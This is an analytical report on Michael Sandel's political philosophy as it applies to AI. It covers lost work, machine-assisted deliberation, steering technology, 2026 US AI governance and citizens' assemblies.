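Jobs were first on Sandel's list. In March 2026 he told Acemoglu that work is a way to earn a living, and also to contribute to the common good and win recognition for it. He treats this recognition as a matter of what he calls contributive justice, which is distinct from the fair distribution of income. He thinks many working people resent a society that honours those who manage money more than those who make things or care for others. Replacing lost wages would therefore not make up for everything people lose when a machine takes over their job.

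Sandel discussed similar issues with Harris. The summary of the Center for Humane Technology's *Is AI Productivity Worth Our Humanity?* (2025) describes him as asking whether democracy can survive if productivity becomes the only goal. Acemoglu drew the clearest link between jobs and citizenship in a question to Sandel. He observed that work often goes along with taking part in democracy, and argued that a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) would not necessarily revive civic life after mass job losses. Sandel said he shared the concern, but his answer was mainly about who steers the technology.

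Retired people have no jobs, yet they vote at higher rates than the young in both the United States and Britain, which counts against the link between work and citizenship. Sandel could reply that retired people spent decades earning respect through work and had long since formed the habits of citizens, which may not be true of people who never find a job. That is reasonable, but it implies that the loss would be slow and hard to test.

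Saffron Huang, an Anthropic researcher on the LibCon panel, gave a reason to worry about mass unemployment that depends less on esteem. She asked what would make AI companies keep paying, if they funded everyone's basic income, once they no longer needed people's work. Citizens would then have little to bargain with. Jefferson worried about a class of people without property for similar reasons. Huang's argument seems to be the strongest civic one against mass unemployment, even if the payments are generous.

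### Machines that help people agree

AI might also help citizens deliberate. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024), describes a system tested by researchers at Google DeepMind. They named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who based democratic legitimacy on open discussion. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a public question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate a vote and showed the members the winning drafts. The members then wrote criticisms, and the system revised the text.

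More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the study. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements also incorporated the minority's criticisms. But the human mediators were other participants, so the study doesn't show that the machine would do better than a professional mediator.

Some governments and politicians have since tried simpler tools. Puja Ohlhaver, a Harvard researcher on the LibCon panel, described Talk to the City, which groups people's comments into clusters of opinion. In a recent election for governor of Tokyo, people sent in their views through a messaging app, and candidates could see where the public agreed and disagreed. California has used a similar approach, Engaged California, to gather residents' views after wildfires. Ohlhaver thinks that with such tools,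 governments no longer have to choose between wide participation and speed. Masnick pointed out that Polis, an earlier tool of this kind, had been available for about ten years but was not widely used.

Sandy Pentland, a computational social scientist at Stanford, makes the broadest case in Stanford HAI's *Sandy Pentland* (2025). He argues that American democracy was designed for towns of a couple of thousand people with a representative living nearby, and that national leaders now live so differently from most people that they don't know what the public wants. Sandel makes much the same complaint about a Congress of graduates. Pentland thinks AI can make discussion cheap enough to be constant and include everyone. His team built deliberation.io, where people post their opinions and see what others think, and he says this tends to produce some consensus.

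Washington, D.C. used the platform to ask residents how they wanted the city to use AI. Residents wanted help with filling in forms and dealing with the bureaucracy. This is a sensible request, and it might save busy people time. But customers would ask the same of any service, and on Sandel's view citizens should also discuss what the city ought to do. The way the city framed the question may have led residents to answer as customers.

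### Would it count as self-government?

Sandel doesn't discuss machine-drafted agreement in his 2026 interviews, so the answer has to be inferred from his theory. His fullest recent account of deliberation is in *Culture Wars & The Myth Of The Neutral State*, his April 2026 conversation with Gardels. There he says that deliberation requires us to listen to one another, and that as we try to persuade others we "sometimes find ourselves being persuaded in turn".

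Suppose again that a town must decide whether to close its hospital. Two hundred residents write down their views at home, a machine drafts a statement that nearly all of them approve, and the council adopts it. The residents have had a real say, perhaps more than they usually get, and this is half of what Sandel means by self-government. It should not matter much that a machine drafted the statement, because clerks and committees have always drafted texts for other people to approve. But the residents had no contact with each other, so a nurse who wants to save the hospital and a shopkeeper who wants lower taxes never had to answer each other's arguments.

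A speaker in a transcript on SayIt, a Taiwanese archive, compares such delegation to sending robots to the gym to lift weights for us. The speaker describes the Habermas Machine as building a digital twin of each person and letting the twins deliberate. That description is unfair to the 2024 study, in which people wrote their own opinions and criticisms, although the machine did predict their votes. But on Sandel's theory, the comparison seems right for a system that really used twins, because citizens would get no practice in deliberating, however good the policies were.

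People who value deliberation for its results may see no problem here. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* explains that advocates of randomly chosen citizen panels argue that the panels are a superior way to combine knowledge. If that is the purpose of deliberation, a machine that combines knowledge better is an improvement. Sandel wants good decisions too, but he also values the habits people acquire by making them together. His view fits the political theorist Danielle Allen's principle that "AI should strengthen human judgment, not replace it," quoted in the European Center for Populism Studies' *Prof. Allen*.

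A good town meeting may be too high a standard for judging the machine. Most residents would never attend one, and many who did would sit in silence while a few confident people talked. For them, the realistic alternative to the machine is no deliberation, and reading a fair summary of a neighbour's objection is at least a start on listening. Sandel could therefore welcome such a tool as preparation for a meeting, or as a way to include people who can't come, and still object if a council used it to replace the meeting.

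The harder problem is what the AI is designed to do. Shirky expects companies to build AI for groups as well as individuals. It could bring out members' disagreements so that they debate them or decide to live with them, or it could find wording that hides them. He thinks commercial incentives favour hiding them. A system that selects for approval, as the Habermas Machine does, runs some risk of this even without a commercial motive, because vague wording is easy to approve. It could automate what Sandel calls the tolerance of avoidance. A council could reduce the risk by publishing the strongest objections next to the agreed statement and asking residents to reply to them, even if fewer people then approved the result.

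## Who should decide what technology is for, and how?

The same company can build AI that helps neighbours answer one another's arguments and AI that takes over their jobs, and at present the company mostly decides which to build. Sandel objected to this in his 2023 conversation with Benítez, saying that citizens should debate and decide democratically what ends AI will serve.

### Is the direction of technology a choice?

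In a March 2026 conversation with Acemoglu, Sandel said Acemoglu's work had persuaded him that people choose the direction of technology, as they choose trade policy. He recalled an old dispute about why inequality had grown, in which defenders of globalisation said that trade policy was political but technology was inevitable. If Silicon Valley's investors set the priorities, Sandel said, innovation will move towards automation, but other social aims could steer it towards making workers more productive.

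A hospital with money for one AI system could buy software that replaces the clerks who book appointments, or software that helps nurses catch complications that otherwise only a specialist would notice. Both might be worth having, but the first takes work away from people, while the second lets them do more. Acemoglu told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the middle class grew when companies needed more workers to make more cars and fridges, and when governments and unions stopped companies from cheating those workers.

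There is good evidence that prices influence what companies invent. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016) that carmakers facing higher fuel prices patented more clean technology and less combustion-engine technology. Taxes may similarly influence automation. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25%, but equipment and software at about 5%. Sandel told Sandbu that he would cut taxes on work, which would narrow this gap. He also suggested to Benítez that governments could invest in valuable uses of AI, as they already do in medicine and defence.

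However, the distinction between helping and replacing workers is less stable than Sandel makes it sound. A tool that suggests a programmer's next line helps the programmer, but a better version of the same tool can do the whole task. A government that subsidised the first version might get the better one a year later. Citizens can still choose whether a hospital may run a ward with fewer nurses, but that choice concerns how people use AI, which may be easier to control than what companies invent.

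Sandel's parallel between technology and globalisation holds up to a point. Politicians from Margaret Thatcher to Angela Merkel said there was no alternative to open markets, and Sandel told Sandbu that the centre-left treated people who objected as narrow and intolerant. But governments had negotiated and signed the trade agreements, and American presidents of both parties later turned to tariffs and subsidies. Sandbu thinks critics like Sandel conflate too many things. He argues that Scandinavian countries kept their economies open while doing much more for social cohesion at home. If he is right, countries had more choice than either side said, which supports Sandel's argument about technology but weakens his case against open trade. The parallel is weaker for AI models that people have already downloaded, because nobody can stop those as easily as customs officers can stop goods at a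 border.

### Nature and society change places

At the end of the Telos interview, Sandel told Benítez that he wanted to explore why people feel able to transform nature but unable to change their social, political and economic arrangements. He said nature used to be a given that people had to adapt to, while they made their institutions themselves. Now people assume they can redesign living things through genetic engineering but treat the economy as practically fixed. He asked Benítez whether he should write about this reversal.

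He doesn't seem to have done so yet. He repeated half of the thought in 2026, when he told Acemoglu that the direction of innovation is no more a fact of nature than hyper-globalisation was. He uses nearly the same words in his endorsement of Acemoglu's *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* (2026). The other half goes back to *The Case against Perfection* (2007), in which Sandel argued that parents who design their children lose the sense that a child is a gift. Foyles lists his next book, *Renewal*, for 30 March 2027, but the publisher's description is about economic populism, patriotism and civic renewal, and does not mention technology.

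The inversion is striking, but people have a reason to find society harder to change. Changing the tax system, unlike editing a gene, requires persuading millions of people, many of whom would lose by it. Some of this difficulty is part of self-government, because a society that a few people could redesign as easily as software would not be governing itself.

### Does competition leave any choice?

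A company that declines to automate may lose its customers to one that does, and a country that restrains its AI companies may fall behind its rivals. If so, citizens would have to do what everyone else did, however much they deliberated.

Sandel best answers the first half of this objection in his discussion of markets with Acemoglu, where he says that a market is made up of rules and would still be a market under different rules. Every company in a country has to obey the same law, so none loses to a domestic competitor by complying. Foreign competition is harder to address. If carmakers abroad automate and those at home don't, the home firms lose orders unless the government imposes tariffs, and then drivers pay more. McCraw made much the same complaint about Brandeis. But hospitals, schools and care homes face little foreign competition, so citizens have much more freedom to decide what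 AI should do there.

Democracies have the least freedom to decide about the most powerful AI systems, because no legislature can bind both the United States and China. According to Reuters, President Trump said in early November 2026 that he did not mind guardrails on AI, as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. States can sometimes agree to restrain themselves, as they did in the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but the Soviet Union signed that treaty and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. An AI treaty would need much better inspection. Sandel has said that some questions must be decided beyond the national level, but he hasn't explained how citizens could take part in those decisions.

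### How Americans governed AI in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, American companies, states and voters were all involved in governing AI. Sandel's standard is that citizens should both deliberate about the common good and have a real say. The analysis below is this report's application of that standard, not his own.

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The accord's commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These steps may be useful, but they are not self-government by Sandel's standard, because the companies can withdraw and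 the public's only part in them was electing the president two years earlier.

The state laws come closer, because elected legislators passed them and companies have to obey. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

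However, these laws govern how safely companies build AI and hardly address what it is for. They also leave much of the judgment to specialists. In Harvard Magazine's *Making Waves with Philosophy*, Sandel complains that officials in the pandemic said they were "just following the science" when closing schools was a political judgment. Similarly, an auditor can tell a legislature how likely a model is to help a hacker, but not how much risk the public should accept in return for better medicine.

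The November midterms came closer to Sandel's question. The law firm WilmerHale described in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* how candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These issues concern what kind of life people want, but a vote for a candidate is also a vote on taxes, immigration and much else. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. A town that debates a data centre and then votes on it is probably the best example of self-government here, though it is deciding on a building rather than the direction of the industry.

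### Building places to argue

Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, observes that public demand for AI regulation has surged, but that polls give only a broad idea of what people want. Sandel wants places where people can form better opinions than the ones they may come up with on the spot for a pollster.

His first suggestion is not-for-profit media. Most commercial television offers shouting matches, he told Benítez, so foundations and the public should support channels that bring people together to argue properly. *Media System, Public Knowledge and Democracy* (2009), by James Curran, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues, offers some evidence for this. In the four countries it compared, people knew more about public affairs where public broadcasting was strong, and the knowledge gap between the advantaged and the disadvantaged was smaller, though the countries also differ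 in many other ways. Public media also depend on politicians. In July 2025 the US Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion of funding for public broadcasting. Foundation money is safer from politicians, but it comes from the rich, who Sandel already thinks have too much influence on politics.

Sandel also wants civic education, both in schools and well beyond them. He told Benítez that it could take place in vocational colleges, unions, congregations and public libraries, and described forums where teachers and lawyers argued with police officers, street sweepers and cleaners. He believes people learn to deliberate by doing it. His evidence in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Professor Michael Sandel Wins Philosophy’s Berggruen Prize* (2025) is that 55% of Harvard students felt comfortable giving their views on controversial topics, compared with 92% of those in his course on justice. This is encouraging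 but doesn't show that the course caused the difference, because students who dislike public argument are unlikely to choose a class that consists of it.

Finally, Sandel wants rich and poor to meet in parks, swimming pools and stadiums. He told Sandbu that sports fans once all queued for the same toilets and got wet in the same rain, until stadiums added luxury boxes for corporate guests. He would end companies' tax deduction for these boxes. But proximity alone may not achieve much. *Social Capital II* (2022), a study of Americans' Facebook friendships by Raj Chetty and colleagues, attributed only about half of the shortage of friendships between rich and poor to a lack of chances to meet, and the rest to people's tendency to befriend their own class even in mixed settings. This tendency was weaker in religious congregations, where people meet every week and do things together. A swimming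 pool, where most people come with their own friends, may do less than Sandel hopes.

### How a citizens' assembly works

None of these places makes decisions. Citizens' assemblies come closer, and Gardels raised the best-known example, the Irish assembly on abortion, with Sandel. Ireland's constitution had protected the life of the unborn since 1983, and politicians were afraid to address the subject. In 2016 the government appointed a judge to chair an assembly of 99 citizens. A polling company had recruited them to match the population by age, sex, region and social class.

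The members spent five weekends on abortion. They heard from doctors, lawyers and ethicists, listened to recordings of women affected by the law, and questioned campaigners from both sides. Between these sessions they talked at small tables, each with a facilitator who made sure everyone could speak. In a secret ballot, 87% wanted to change the constitutional provision, and 64% thought abortion should be lawful for any reason, most of them with a limit on the length of the pregnancy. A parliamentary committee studied their report, the government proposed an amendment, and 66.4% of voters approved it in May 2018.

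This supports Sandel against Bell, who thought such questions were too dangerous for politics. But in an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three quarters of voters said they had not changed their minds in the previous five years. The assembly may have done more to show politicians what the public would accept than to persuade anyone who did not attend.

Assemblies on AI have been smaller. In Britain, 36 people sat on two citizens' juries, each lasting five days, to consider whether an AI system should explain its decisions if that made it less accurate. According to Sabine van der Veer and colleagues' *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), the jurors put accuracy first in medical cases such as diagnosing strokes. In recruitment and criminal justice, they thought explanations mattered at least as much. This distinction is sensible and suggests that ordinary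 people can handle the subject, though it is less clear that anyone had to take their views into account.

Taiwan went further in March 2024, when investment scams using fabricated videos of famous people were spreading online. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and chose about 450 people to deliberate by video in groups of about ten. That July, parliament passed a law that can make platforms pay victims' losses if they fail to deal with fraudulent advertisements. Scams had already angered the public, so the law might have passed without the deliberation. In 2023, Meta gathered 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. But Meta picked the questions and could ignore the answers, so it was only consulting its customers, and on Sandel's view citizens need more power than that.

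### Who answers to the voters?

Voters had not elected the 99 Irish citizens and could not remove them. Sandel responds that an assembly can leave the decision to elected politicians and still make them explain why they disagree with it. In Ireland, voters also make the final decision on amendments. In 2024 they rejected two that originated in another assembly's work, one by about 74% to 26%.

Politicians who only have to explain themselves can also fail to act on a report. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, describes how Paris has made this harder. The city's permanent citizens' assembly had 43 ideas about homelessness. Its members met city politicians and officials three times, and together they turned the ideas into a bill with 20 measures, which the elected council passed in July 2024. Members of the opposition parties had been invited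 to every full session. This seems a good model for AI policy, where amateurs need to find out early which of their ideas are workable. But officials who take part can also talk citizens out of good ideas.

Sandel would go much further. In his April 2026 interview with Gardels, he suggested that a state or even the whole country might choose one chamber of its legislature by lottery and elect the other. He thinks this would reduce the influence of money on politics and bring in people without degrees, who make up 62% of Americans but only about 5% of the House of Representatives. Members chosen by lottery would serve long enough to learn the issues and then give way to others. Sandel raised the old worry that ordinary people would act out of self-interest, but answered that Congress now deliberates so badly that a chamber chosen by lottery might well do better.

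That is a fair point about quality, but it doesn't address accountability. Members of a lottery chamber that can block laws would have real power without having to face re-election. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that everyone else would have to defer blindly to people they had not chosen. This should particularly trouble Sandel, who thinks people become citizens by taking part. If a chamber had 435 members who served for two years, an American's chance of sitting in it during sixty years of adult life would be about one in 20,000. The more modest arrangement in the German-speaking region of Belgium seems easier to defend. A standing council of 24 citizens, drawn by lot, sets topics for assemblies, and the elected parliament has to respond.

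### The people outside the room

Some political scientists object more broadly that assemblies treat politics as a calm discussion among strangers who then go home. They argue that lasting democracy depends on parties, unions and movements, whose members have interests to defend and learn to bargain because they will meet again. David Robinson describes such a public in *Voices in the Code* (2022). American doctors, patients and donors' families argued for a decade about what would be fair in the algorithm that decides who gets a donated kidney. Not everyone liked the result, but most could accept it.

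Hollywood's screenwriters are another example. They struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use it. They did more to change the direction of a technology in their own workplace than any assembly has done. But the negotiations left out viewers and workers without a strong union, whom an assembly can include.

Sandel could accept most of this objection. He told Harvard Magazine that new forms of participation should supplement representative government, and in the April interview he named trade unions and congregations among the places where people learn to reason together. His heroes in the civil rights movement had interests to defend and met every week. But when he talks about recovering the art of listening, he leaves little room for strikes and hard bargaining, which people who want a say over AI will probably also need.

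### Is there time?

Acemoglu agreed with Sandel that citizens could steer AI, but pointed out that it is currently moving towards automation and giving a few people control of the public square. "Perhaps through deliberation," he said, "but do we have the time?" Sandel said it was an open question and that people have to try. At the end, Acemoglu asked again whether they could act before the damage became irreversible. Sandel said this was the biggest question for him too, and admitted that it was late, but urged people to begin anyway.

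That reply is honest, but it hardly answers the question. Ireland took about eighteen months from the assembly's first weekend on abortion to the referendum, and the kidney algorithm took ten years. Leading AI companies release new models every few months, so an assembly that tried to judge a particular model would usually be too late. It could more usefully settle questions that stay the same from one model to the next, such as which decisions about patients or prisoners must always be made by a person. Taiwan's experience suggests that citizens can do this in weeks when a government is ready to act.

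The delay matters more if Acemoglu is right about the public square. Citizens who put off the decision may later have to debate it using platforms and chatbots owned by the companies they want to control. This is a reason to start with short-term rules that keep options open, even before the public has decided what it wants AI to be for. Legislators and officials would have to write most of those rules, with less deliberation than Sandel would like.
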